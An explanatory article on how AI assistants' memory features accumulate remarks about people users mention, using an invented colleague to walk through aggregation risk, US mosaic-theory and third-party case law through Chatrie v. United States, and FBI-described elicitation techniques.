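# Conversational AI memory and the accumulation of sensitive information about other people

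## How assistants remember what users say about other people

Conversational AI assistants are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. All four can now carry information from one conversation into later ones, which their makers call memory. Meta AI gained memory at the end of 2024, at first only in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). The companies present memory as a convenience that saves users from repeating themselves.

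Much of what users tell assistants concerns other people. A manager asks how to handle a difficult employee, or a daughter asks about her father's prescriptions. The employee and the father are mentioned persons, meaning people a user talks about who aren't taking part in the conversation. ("Third party" is the everyday phrase, but in American search law it means the company that holds the data.) One remark about a mentioned person is usually harmless, but problems arise with aggregation, which means combining separate items so that they reveal what none reveals alone.

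In a hypothetical case, a woman who runs a garden centre uses an assistant for her paperwork. In early March she asks for a staff rota and mentions that a colleague, Ben, is away every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday morning. Two weeks later, while ordering food for a staff lunch, she adds that Ben avoids bananas and tomatoes. In April she rules him out for a trade fair because he cannot travel for more than two days, though he has never told her why and she has never wondered.

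Together the remarks suggest kidney dialysis. Patients who have dialysis at a clinic commonly go three times a week for several hours. Ben's timetable fits this pattern, with a longest gap of two clear days between Saturday and Tuesday. Many dialysis patients also have to limit potassium, and bananas and tomatoes are rich in it. This isn't proof, since Ben may look after a child on those mornings and dislike tomatoes, but someone deciding whether to promote or insure him might act on it anyway.

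### From a typed remark to a later answer

An assistant's language model retains nothing of a conversation once it has produced its answer, so even within a single conversation, the application around it sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, back to the model with each new one. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, calls such models "stateless" and says the application does the remembering. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, separate three things that people lump together as memory: what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model; the context, which is the text available to the model during the current exchange; and whatever the application keeps for future use.

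The remark about Ben's mornings therefore goes first into the chat log, the stored text of past conversations, where it stays as the user typed it. The log can also hold things the user never saw. Zweifel-Keegan points out that developers may keep the hidden steps a chatbot works through before it answers, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "model thinking steps", chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data the company collects. If a model had guessed something about Ben's health while drafting the rota, that guess could be stored even if it was never shown to the user.

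The application may then save the remark as a memory, a short note that the assistant writes from a conversation and can use in later ones. For the rota, it might read "Colleague Ben is unavailable on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings." *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how ChatGPT does this. One of the model's tools, named "bio", stores, updates and deletes memory entries. The text that the model sends to the tool becomes the entry. Each call to the tool appears in the user's exported data, so the researchers could match an entry to the message that prompted it.

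The researchers studied ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had requested under European data-protection law and then donated. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries. To find out who had started each one, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages contained such a request, equivalent to about 4% of the entries, so the system started the other 96% on its own. This search can miss oddly phrased requests or count messages that use "store" to mean a shop, but neither error seems likely to account for so large a difference. Sixty-five of the 80 people had at least one entry and only 25 had ever asked for one, so about 40 had entries without having requested any.

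For the person mentioned, a requested memory differs considerably from an unprompted one. A user who types "remember that Ben is off on Tuesdays" is choosing to store information about Ben, and might at least hesitate first. The garden-centre manager made no such choice, because she was only asking for a rota. Companies nonetheless advertise unprompted memory with examples about other people. RetailWire quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on asking Meta AI for bedtime stories for his daughters: "it remembers they love mermaids."

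Loomba and Leong explain that a memory system must also work out how new information relates to what it already holds and what to do when the two conflict. If a user moves from Delhi to Chicago, the system should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi. This process can go wrong when the system confuses the user with someone the user mentions. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system records that the user no longer has the allergy.

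Assistants do this merging in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the older version of ChatGPT's memory is a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Claude files its notes by topic. In a summary or a topic file about the garden-centre staff, Ben's mornings and Ben's diet could end up a line apart. The linking cue that brings them together is just the name "Ben". A linking cue is a name, code or detail shared by two items that shows they concern the same person.

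The last step is retrieval. When the user starts a new conversation, the application looks for stored material relevant to the request and adds it to the context. Many systems do this with embeddings, numerical representations of text that place passages of similar meaning close together. A question about dinner can therefore retrieve an old note about gluten even if the two share no words. OpenAI states that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when more context is likely to improve the answer.

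Chat logs, saved memories and the summaries drawn from them make up the record, which is everything a provider holds from one user's conversations. Ben's three remarks would probably sit in it like this:

| Remark about Ben | In the chat log | As a saved memory | What could call it up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings | The rota conversation, early March | Likely, because it bears on every future rota | Requests about shifts or dates |
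| Avoids bananas and tomatoes | The staff lunch conversation, mid-March | Likely, as a standing fact about food | Requests about meals or events |
| Cannot travel for more than two days | The trade fair conversation, April | Less certain, because it came up over a single trip | Requests about travel, if the assistant can search old chats |

If the manager asks in June for help with a three-day staff outing, the application may give the model all three remarks at once, because dates, meals and travel all matter to the request. The remarks would then appear together in the context even if no stored note had combined them.

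### What the four assistants keep by default

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual Claude accounts, free and paid, and off for organisations until an administrator enables it. Claude saves topics during the conversation without being asked. On paid plans, it can also search old chats by default.

Gemini's use of past chats is likewise on by default in the countries for which Google has announced a default setting. These include Britain (Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*) and Canada (an earlier Google announcement). In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the feature was reaching all free users outside Europe.

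According to Meta's help page in March 2026, Meta AI saves a detail when the user asks it to or when the software recognises one as relevant, then displays "Memory updated". Meta also makes details from one account available in the user's other linked accounts. OpenAI gives no single default for ChatGPT because memory features vary by plan, region and workspace. The donated histories suggest that most regular users have had memory turned on.

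Companies advertise their assistants' ability to remember facts about people their users mention. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who asks for an update for a manager without having to explain who she is or how she likes her updates written. Google's Personal Intelligence option connects Gemini to a user's email, photos and search history. In March 2026, when it was open only to American subscribers, Google described it as giving insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". The closest match to Ben's lunch is in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), which announced an agent that carries out tasks for its user. Meta promises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once" and will recall friends' dietary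 restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.

By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, race, religion or politics, although a user can switch that on. It never saves some items, including criminal history and immigration status. Meta AI may need an explicit request to remember certain topics. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it, and Google warns that Gemini may draw on sensitive information from past chats when memory is on. Claude's default is the most protective of the four, but it works by subject. Ben's three remarks are on their face about a rota, a lunch and a trade fair, so Claude could still store them all.

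Assistants store saved memories separately from the chat log, so deleting one may not delete the other. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation leaves the notes that came from it. Meta cautions that Meta AI may still refer to a detail deleted from its memory if the user has recently chatted about it. In *Make the switch*, Google invites people to transfer their memories and full chat history from a rival assistant, which would also transfer anything those chats contain about Ben.

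Separate settings control whether companies train their models on what users say. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information for training when "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google may do the same when "Keep activity" is on, and has human reviewers read some of the chats. With Muse, Meta can train on the queries people send to its models unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A remark about Ben might be saved to memory, added to training data, or both. Loomba and Leong note that a company can typically search, correct and erase a saved memory, whereas training leaves its effects somewhere in the model's parameters, where nobody can simply look Ben up.

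An OpenAI product lead put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Gemini's app had passed a billion monthly users a few days earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Adding the two figures would mean little, because they cover different periods and many people use both products. But either figure alone makes it likely that most people with a job or a family in a country where internet access is common know someone who talks to an assistant.

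### Why mentioned persons are in a different position

Users can change what an assistant has stored. ChatGPT users can open a summary of what the system holds and correct it, Claude users can read and edit each topic, and Meta AI users can tap a notice to see the list of saved details. All four companies let users delete saved details, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also have a setting that turns memory off. All of these controls are in the account of the user who shared the information.

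Ben has no account or settings page, and the notice that a memory has been updated appears on his manager's screen. If the note about his mornings is wrong, only she can fix it, and she has little reason to check. She benefits from better rotas, but he would bear any harm from the combined information. He can't avoid the risk by not using assistants himself, because what the assistant records about him depends on what other people type.

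Google acknowledges that Gemini processes "personal data about others" that users have given it, and notes that under some privacy laws people may object to the processing of their data or ask for corrections. To use such a right, Ben would first have to suspect that a record mentioned him, and then work out which company held it and under which user's name. Google asks users to get permission before they record someone in a voice chat or use someone's face or voice, but this request doesn't cover a typed sentence about a colleague's Tuesdays.

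People disagree about whether anything has gone wrong for Ben, and if so, when. Mosaic theory is the legal idea that a collection of items can be sensitive even if no single item is, or that gathering them can amount to a search even if no single step does. On this view, the harm lies in the collecting and begins when the three remarks are in one record. The literature on elicitation, the practice of drawing information from someone through conversation without making the aim apparent, points to the assistant's questions, since a friendly "Is Ben all right?" could bring out far more than is needed for a rota. Under contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is respected when information flows by the norms of the setting in which it was shared, the harm depends on where Ben's timetable goes after it leaves the staff room. Some would see hardly any harm, because people have always talked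 about their colleagues and private notes do nothing to Ben unless somebody misuses them.

Three remedies are available. Minimisation, which means collecting, storing or using only the information a task needs, would keep more of Ben's details out of saved memory. Shorter retention, which means the provider keeps the record or any part of it for less time, might result in the remark about his mornings being deleted before the user makes the one about travel. Under the third remedy, refusal to probe, the assistant would write the rota without asking where Ben goes on Tuesdays.

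## Mosaic theory and the view that the collection is the harm

Nothing Ben's manager typed would have embarrassed Ben on its own. People who see the collection as the harm accept this and base their argument on it. They argue that what a fact reveals depends on what else the reader knows, so nobody can tell whether it is sensitive by looking at it alone, and the facts should be judged together.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one in a thousand people like Ben is on dialysis, and each of the three remarks is ten times likelier to be true of someone on dialysis than of someone who isn't. One remark raises the chance that Ben is on dialysis from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, so dialysis is still a poor guess. If the remarks are independent clues, all three together multiply the odds by a thousand, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2. The remark about travel raises the odds no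 more than the one about the rota, though it seems to give Ben away because it comes last.

The strongest version of the argument adds a point about effort. Three remarks about Ben may never be combined if each is remembered by a different person. Once they are in one searchable record, somebody can combine them just by asking a question that touches on all three, and Ben won't know when it happens. The decisive step is therefore to gather the remarks and keep them together. American judges have argued over versions of this idea for half a century. They first used it to help the government keep its own secrets, and only later to limit what the government could learn about people.

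### Keeping the government's secrets

When Victor Marchetti joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), he promised in writing not to disclose classified information. He worked there for almost fourteen years and became executive assistant to the deputy director. After resigning in 1969, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and a critical magazine article, and he sent a publisher the outline of a book about his experiences. The government sued to make him submit his writing for approval before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced his promise, but only for classified information that wasn't already public.

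The lasting part of the opinion is Chief Judge Haynsworth's conclusion that judges should not review whether the agency had classified something properly. He wrote that judging the importance of one item often requires knowing many others, so an item that seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broader view. Judges don't have that broader view of foreign intelligence. Judge Craven agreed with the result but not with the bar on review. He would have presumed that each classification was reasonable and let the challenger try to prove otherwise.

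Six years later the same passage helped defeat a lawsuit over surveillance. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, had intercepted their messages without warrants. The NSA's computers scanned large volumes of communications for words and names on watchlists, which over time included about 1,200 Americans. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the NSA must say if it had acquired the plaintiffs' messages. The government refused to say, citing the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release could endanger national security.

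The judges sided with the government. If the NSA admitted having one activist's messages and denied having another's, a foreign government that had been in touch with both could work out which circuits the NSA was monitoring. Judge Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous-looking pieces, and he quoted *Marchetti* on why courts should defer. Without an answer from the NSA, the plaintiffs couldn't prove their case. Judge Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear it and objected that his colleagues had turned a rule of evidence into a shield for unlawful surveillance. The theory benefited the NSA, although the plaintiffs might well have thought it described what the NSA had done to them.

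The Supreme Court endorsed the reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had asked for the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. They relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records unless an exemption applies. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom Congress had given the CIA's director broad authority to protect. The director could also withhold the names of their institutions, because an observer might use such harmless-looking details to work out who the researchers were.

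By then at least one court had applied the same reasoning to patients. In 1982, according to the Department of Justice, a district court allowed the Navy to withhold printouts showing the total quantities of prescription drugs dispensed to the office of the doctor who treats members of Congress. The printouts named no patients, but the court found that someone who knew what the drugs were for could use the printouts to learn intimate details of a patient's care. The ruling was under appeal when the department described it, so it is an example of the reasoning and not a settled rule. Of these early cases, it is the closest to Ben's, because the concern was that someone could infer an individual's health from dull records.

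### Protecting individuals from the government

The Supreme Court strengthened the idea's place in privacy law with *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A television journalist and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people. Most entries came from events that were public in a courthouse file or at a local police station. The journalists argued that Medico could have little privacy interest in public facts.

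The justices disagreed, because they saw a vast difference between records scattered across the country, which a diligent searcher might find, and a computerised summary in one place. The difficulty of finding the scattered records gave people a protection the Court called "practical obscurity", and releasing the summary would destroy that protection. The FBI could therefore refuse the request. Nobody suggested that the FBI should break up its files. The justices objected to disclosure, and they took it seriously because the information had been compiled.

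Police surveillance raised a harder question because the government was collecting the information. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, an intrusion has counted as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Judges traditionally applied this test to each act of surveillance separately. Because anyone can see a driver on a public road, observing the car once would not be a search, and under this approach neither would observing it a thousand times.

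In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit broke with that method. Police had put a GPS tracker on the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and followed his movements for four weeks. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that Jones had not exposed all his movements to the public, because there was practically no chance that a stranger would watch them all. He added that the whole reveals more than its parts. An observer learns little about a woman from one visit to a gynaecologist, but might infer that she is pregnant if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. In support, Ginsburg cited the mosaic theory that the government had been using in national security cases, and quoted the line about the uninformed that had started with Marchetti's book.

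When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), a majority ruled for Jones on the narrower ground that the police had physically trespassed on his car. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that echoed *Maynard*. Justice Alito, joined by three others, accepted short-term tracking on public roads but said that four weeks of it went too far. He noted that before computers, long surveillance was so difficult and costly that the police rarely attempted it. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people reasonably expect that nobody will record and aggregate their public movements in a way that reveals their politics, religion or sex lives. She also warned that even short-term monitoring could be revealing.

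The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records, which phone companies create each time a phone connects to a mast. The records contained 12,898 location points. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, and that access to seven days of the records was a search. He left open whether the government could obtain records for a shorter period without constitutional limits. *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*, a 2021 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes his reasoning as a two-stage test. A court first asks whether this type of data could, in aggregate, reveal a person's private life, and then whether the amount taken in that case did so.

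### Two hours from an all-encompassing database

The next case concerned a much shorter period. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed to have been talking on a mobile phone beforehand, and the police had few other leads. At the time, Google ran a service called Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched it on. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a boundary on a map. Google first gave them an hour of anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union. It then added data covering a two-hour period for nine of those users, including their movements elsewhere, and finally named three, including Okello Chatrie.

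In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five, Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons, and three justices dissented. The majority left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further and held the later stages unlawful, because the warrant let the officers choose whom to examine more closely. The officers had first asked for fuller data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

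The government's main argument used mosaic theory to defend limited collection. It argued that if information reveals a person's life only when many pieces are combined, the police should be free to collect a few. Its lawyers said that a single stop at a doctor's office does not by itself show why someone went, and that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone's life.

Kagan gave several answers, not all of which have the same implications. One was that the government had its facts wrong. A single trip can be private if it is to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and the data in this case showed people going to homes, a school and a hospital. Another, which Kagan treated as more fundamental, was that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on "the quality or quantity of information" the police obtain. An officer who opens a front door a crack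 and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

She then argued that a two-hour limit does little to restrain officials who can choose their two hours, with hindsight, from an "all-encompassing database". She worried that the government could reach all of a phone user's movements and so possessed "a virtual panopticon", a reference to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards can watch any inmate at any time. She wrote that the ability to pick out the useful hours was more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its power.

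Lawyers have read the decision in two ways. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that it "may spell the practical end" of mosaic theory. The theory was needed only while small amounts of data fell outside the Fourth Amendment, to explain how enough of them together could fall inside it. If the Amendment covers even two hours of data, that explanation is unnecessary. The passage about the rug supports this reading, since its reasoning would protect a single location point as readily as a month of them.

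On the other reading, mosaic theory survives and the concern shifts from what the police take to what the database holds. The two-stage test in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* predates the decision by five years but describes this shift well. The justices kept the first stage, which concerns what the data could reveal in aggregate, and dropped the second. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, published the week of the ruling, calls the decision "narrow and incremental" but suggests that the refusal to give the government a panopticon may be its most important message.

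Each reading is partly right. Police who want phone location data from a company no longer have to count hours, so the mosaic theory no longer serves as a working test for that kind of data. But it still explains why two hours of data from Google differ from two hours of an officer following a car, because the data are alarming only as part of the larger collection. Kagan, however, presented the database as an additional reason for a rule she had already justified, so a later court could keep the rule without adopting that reason.

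In dissent, Justice Alito, who had done much to bring duration into the law in *Jones*, wanted to keep it as a factor, which the majority had given up. He thought two hours was plainly too short to build an intimate picture of someone, and that data from a circle around a credit union fell far short of a record of a person's whole life. Justice Barrett, who said she did not disagree with *Carpenter*, agreed with him that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in this data. Both held that the harm depends on the pieces of information the police actually obtain, which is the older form of mosaic theory.

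### The third-party doctrine

Ben's manager gave her remarks to a company, and under the law of the 1970s that might have defeated any Fourth Amendment claim. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to someone else lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it, and the government can obtain it from the recipient without conducting a search. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which a bank customer could not object when his bank gave the authorities his cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which applied the same rule to the numbers a man had dialled on his home telephone. The justices reasoned that both men had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

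In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to cell-site records for two reasons. The records were far more revealing than a list of phone numbers, and people don't really share them, because anyone who carries a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without a phone. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that the second reason didn't apply, because nobody has to use Location History and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on.

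The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Google had repeatedly prompted users and told some that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without the service, but it hadn't told them in those prompts how often it would log their position or that the police might get the data. Kagan also noted that almost everything on a smartphone requires some choice by the user, including sending an email, storing a photograph or adding a calendar entry. If people lost their protection with each choice, they would have hardly any left. She concluded that people don't surrender private information to the government by using their phones in ordinary ways.

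She did not say how far this goes. Justice Gorsuch wondered whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through apps. He would have scrapped both the doctrine and the test from *Katz* and asked whose property the data was. Google's terms called the location data the user's information, and the user could edit, export or delete it, so he compared it to a diary that Chatrie had left with Google. Justice Alito had the opposite concern. Bank records can also show which clinics and churches a person pays, and he asked why the police would need a warrant for location data but not for those records. He asked the same about Amazon purchases, Google searches and payment logs, and added that the lines will get harder to draw as companies combine a user's data from several services.

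The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) finds "serious doubt" about whether the doctrine still works for digital information, and mentions warrants that ask Google who typed certain search terms. The majority didn't discuss conversations with AI assistants. A chat log is more like the emails and documents on Kagan's list than Miller's deposit slips, so a user has a reasonable argument for protection, but no holding in *Chatrie* settles the question.

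### Claims nobody can test and lines nobody can draw

The best-known criticism of the government's version came from David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepted that pieces of information can be worth more together, but he objected to how agencies used this idea in court, which they did more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An official could claim that an unremarkable document might help an adversary who combined it with other information. The official couldn't explain how without revealing what the agency wanted to protect, and the judge couldn't prove the claim wrong, so an agency could make it about any document. Pozen called such claims unfalsifiable and argued that judges should scrutinise them more closely.

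Defenders of deference reply that mistakes can do serious harm and that proof in open court would cause the damage the secrecy is meant to prevent. Judges can partly avoid this problem by reading the evidence in private. The judges in *Halkin* did so and found that it supported the government. Judge Bazelon read the same affidavits and was unpersuaded, which suggests that judges can evaluate such claims rather than simply accept them.

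Pozen's criticism applies to assistants too. If any remark about Ben might complete a picture of him, then every remark is sensitive, and the theory no longer helps anyone decide what to store. But his main difficulty, that the CIA's critics couldn't see the other pieces, is smaller here because the provider has them in the same record. The provider can give the whole record to a careful reader or a model, and researchers can measure what they infer about Ben. The test is imperfect because nobody knows what else a future reader will know about him. An employer who has seen Ben's sick notes, for example, needs fewer remarks than a stranger to complete the picture.

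In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), law professor Orin Kerr urged courts to abandon the version that protects individuals, largely because he thought they would never apply it consistently. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* sets out the questions critics have raised about how much data is too much, whether courts should combine separate periods or data from different kinds of surveillance, and whether information about other people counts. The police have to decide whether to get a warrant before they begin surveillance, but under a mosaic test they find out whether they needed one only when a judge considers the results together.

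Decisions after *Carpenter* suggest that Kerr was right to worry. The note describes one court that held that obtaining two days of cell-site records was not a search, reasoning that a short record is like a single snapshot of someone in the street. Another court held that obtaining three days of records was a search, reasoning that three days hardly differ from seven. A person's expectation of privacy is unlikely to change between the second day and the third.

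One reply is to assess the technology rather than the amount of surveillance in each case. David Gray and Danielle Citron, whose proposal the note summarises, would treat every use of a method as a search if the method can support broad and indiscriminate surveillance, considering what it can do, at what scale and at what cost. Kerr later proposed something similar for the records that *Carpenter* covers, under which learning any fact from a protected kind of record counts as a search. Kerr had offered the line-drawing problem as a reason to reject mosaic theory, but in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court used it as a reason to protect all the data, however short the period. Kagan asked whether the limit would be two hours, six hours or a day, and whether an officer could take six hours of data, wait thirty minutes and take six more.

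The same puzzle arises when an assistant stores details about Ben, but the same solution would have greater drawbacks. In the invented calculation, each remark multiplies the odds by the same amount, so there is no natural point at which the collection becomes sensitive. A rule that covered every detail about a mentioned person would avoid this problem, as Kagan's rule does for location data. But under Kagan's rule the police can still get the data with a warrant, and the garden-centre manager would have no similar exception. If the assistant may keep nothing about Ben, she has to explain his mornings again each time she plans a rota.

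### What carries over to an assistant's memory

The theory's central factual claim doesn't depend on who holds the information. Ben's timetable, diet and travel limits point to the same illness whether they are in a spy agency's files or a shop manager's chat log. A filter that checks each remark for sensitive subjects, as Claude's default does, therefore has the weakness Haynsworth identified in judges who look at one document at a time.

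The law itself is much harder to apply to a private company. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, and a company that stores what its customers type is not conducting a search. Google held Location History for years, and the search in *Chatrie* happened when the police acquired some of it. In the secrecy cases, the feared harm was that an adversary would obtain and assemble the pieces, and in *Reporters Committee* it was that the FBI would release the file. None of these cases holds that a private company does wrong merely by bringing facts together. They support the narrower claim that a collection makes later access, disclosure or use more dangerous. Someone who thinks the collection already harms Ben needs a further argument, perhaps that it is unfair to expose him to a risk he didn't choose and can't see.

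Mentioned persons also have a weaker position than the people who won these cases. Kagan stressed that users reasonably regard their location data as their own, and Gorsuch called it their property. On either view, the chat log belongs to the manager. Alito denied that Chatrie owned the historical facts about his own movements, and noted that defendants can't rely on other people's Fourth Amendment rights. If the police searched the manager's account unlawfully and found evidence against Ben, Ben probably couldn't challenge the search. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, adds that judges usually consider such searches only after the police have found evidence of a crime, in cases where the other people in the data aren't represented, and may then weigh only the defendant's privacy.

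*Halkin* briefly addressed people who were only mentioned in messages. The plaintiffs had argued that if a name was on an NSA watchlist, the court should presume that the agency had intercepted that person's messages. The D.C. Circuit refused, partly because the computers would also have selected messages between other people that only mentioned the name. Judge Robb thought this had probably happened often, since North Vietnamese officials would have reported on their meetings with American activists. He held that such messages were "not relevant" to the lawsuit. An agency could therefore have built a file on an activist entirely from what others said, and the activist would have had no claim over it in that case.

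*Reporters Committee* is the closest supporting case. Charles Medico had neither written his rap sheet nor held it, yet the justices recognised his interest in keeping the compiled version from strangers. Ben is in much the same position. His colleagues may all know about his mornings, and someone at lunch may have noticed the bananas, but those observations would normally fade or stay with different people, whereas a chat log keeps them and makes them searchable. The comparison is limited because the FBI filed rap sheets under the name of the person they described, while an assistant's record is filed under the user's account. Someone looking for Ben has to know whose account to search, and then needs his name to link the entries to him.

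The panopticon is a poorer fit. Location History was so powerful because it was nearly complete, and a record that mentions Ben is nothing like that:

| | Location History in *Chatrie* | The record that mentions Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | The tracked person's own phone | His manager, when she has a reason to mention him |
| How much there is | About 720 location points a day | Three remarks in March and April |
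| Who can view and delete it | The tracked person | His manager |
| What a reader gets | Places and times | Statements about him, which may be wrong |

The gaps in the record make it less revealing, but they also make errors more likely, since nothing in it shows that Ben spends his Tuesdays looking after a child. If a provider combined what his manager, sister and friends had each typed, it would have a fuller record and would know things about Ben that no single user had told it. That would make the case for calling the collection itself the harm much stronger.

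The cases also leave out some of the ways collected information travels. Just Security notes that *Chatrie* doesn't address whether the government may buy comparable data from brokers. Lopez describes a pending Senate bill that would restrict such purchases. She also points out that Google sometimes protected people better than the courts did. It objected to about 3,000 geofence warrants that judges had signed, and the police didn't pursue about 2,500 of them.

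In July 2025 Google did what the collection view recommends by moving Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An assistant's provider could do the same with saved memories and chat logs. That would remove the company's central collection, along with the risk that somebody demands, steals or searches it. But Ben's three remarks would still be together on his manager's laptop, where her assistant could combine them the next time she asked about a staff outing.

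## Elicitation and the view that the questions are the harm

Ben's manager made all three remarks without prompting. Critics of the collection start from remarks like these, which people have already made. Others worry about an earlier stage, when an assistant can ask questions whose answers also go into the record.

They reason that people guard secrets but not the details that could reveal them. If the manager knew that Ben was on dialysis, she would probably hesitate to type it. But she would readily mention how long he is away or how he seems when he comes in, because neither sounds like a secret. Whoever steers the conversation can therefore choose which details accumulate and pick ones that fit together.

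The invented numbers from the mosaic calculation show how much asking could matter. Three remarks brought the chance that Ben is on dialysis to about 1 in 2. Suppose the assistant now asks how he is when he gets to work on those days, and the manager says he is usually worn out. If that is also ten times more likely to be true of someone on dialysis, the chance rises to about 10 in 11. Someone who already suspects dialysis can ask for the detail that would confirm it or rule it out, while a volunteered remark would be this informative only by luck.

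Questions also shift responsibility toward the company. When a user volunteers a remark about a colleague, the company can fairly say that the user chose to make it. That defence is weaker if the company's product asked for the information.

### What counts as elicitation

A leaflet by the FBI (2015) for people whose work gives them access to valuable information defines elicitation as a conversation meant to collect information that isn't readily available, "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". The conversation can take place in person, by phone or in writing, and the person who gives the information away may never realise it.

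Elicitation can be harmless. The FBI gives the example of someone planning a surprise party, who has to find out a friend's schedule and favourite foods without revealing why. Those are much the same facts that the manager gave about Ben. Elicitation becomes a problem, in the FBI's account, when a skilled elicitor obtains something valuable that the speaker never meant to share. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency protects American defence secrets, and its *Elicitation* (2025) instead describes a technique of "nefarious actors" such as foreign intelligence services, criminals and business rivals. In both definitions, somebody wants the information, which matters when the questions come from an assistant.

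The speaker and the subject can be different people. One technique on the FBI's list, "Target the Outsider", is to ask people about an organisation they don't belong to. Friends, relatives and suppliers often know useful things about it, but nobody has taught them what to keep quiet. Ben's manager is similarly an outsider to his medical care. She knows his timetable and what he eats, and nobody has told her that either is sensitive.

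The FBI also lists the habits that elicitors exploit, including politeness, gossip and the wish to seem well informed. The most important one for Ben is the tendency to underestimate what information is worth, especially when the speaker doesn't know how else someone could use it.

### How to recognise the main approaches

The approaches below are from the FBI's list. The lines about Ben are invented examples of what a curious acquaintance of his manager might say.

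| Approach | How it might sound | Why people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "You're so good with your staff. How do you manage around Ben's hours?" | Praise encourages people to show what they know |
| Offering a confidence | "Between us, my deputy is off three mornings a week for treatment." | People feel they should offer something similar in return |
| False statement | "I suppose Ben's at college on those mornings." | People like to correct mistakes |
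| Feigned prior knowledge | "All those hospital visits must be hard to plan around." | There seems little point in hiding what the other person knows |
| Patient listening | "That sounds like a lot for you to deal with." | People with a complaint want somebody to hear it |

Flattery works even on modest people, since someone who turns down the credit for a project will often explain who deserves it. An elicitor can also share a confidence, which may be made up, to draw one out in return. In the FBI's example, an engineer says that his company's infrared sensors are only 80% accurate at a certain distance, then asks someone from another company whether theirs are any better.

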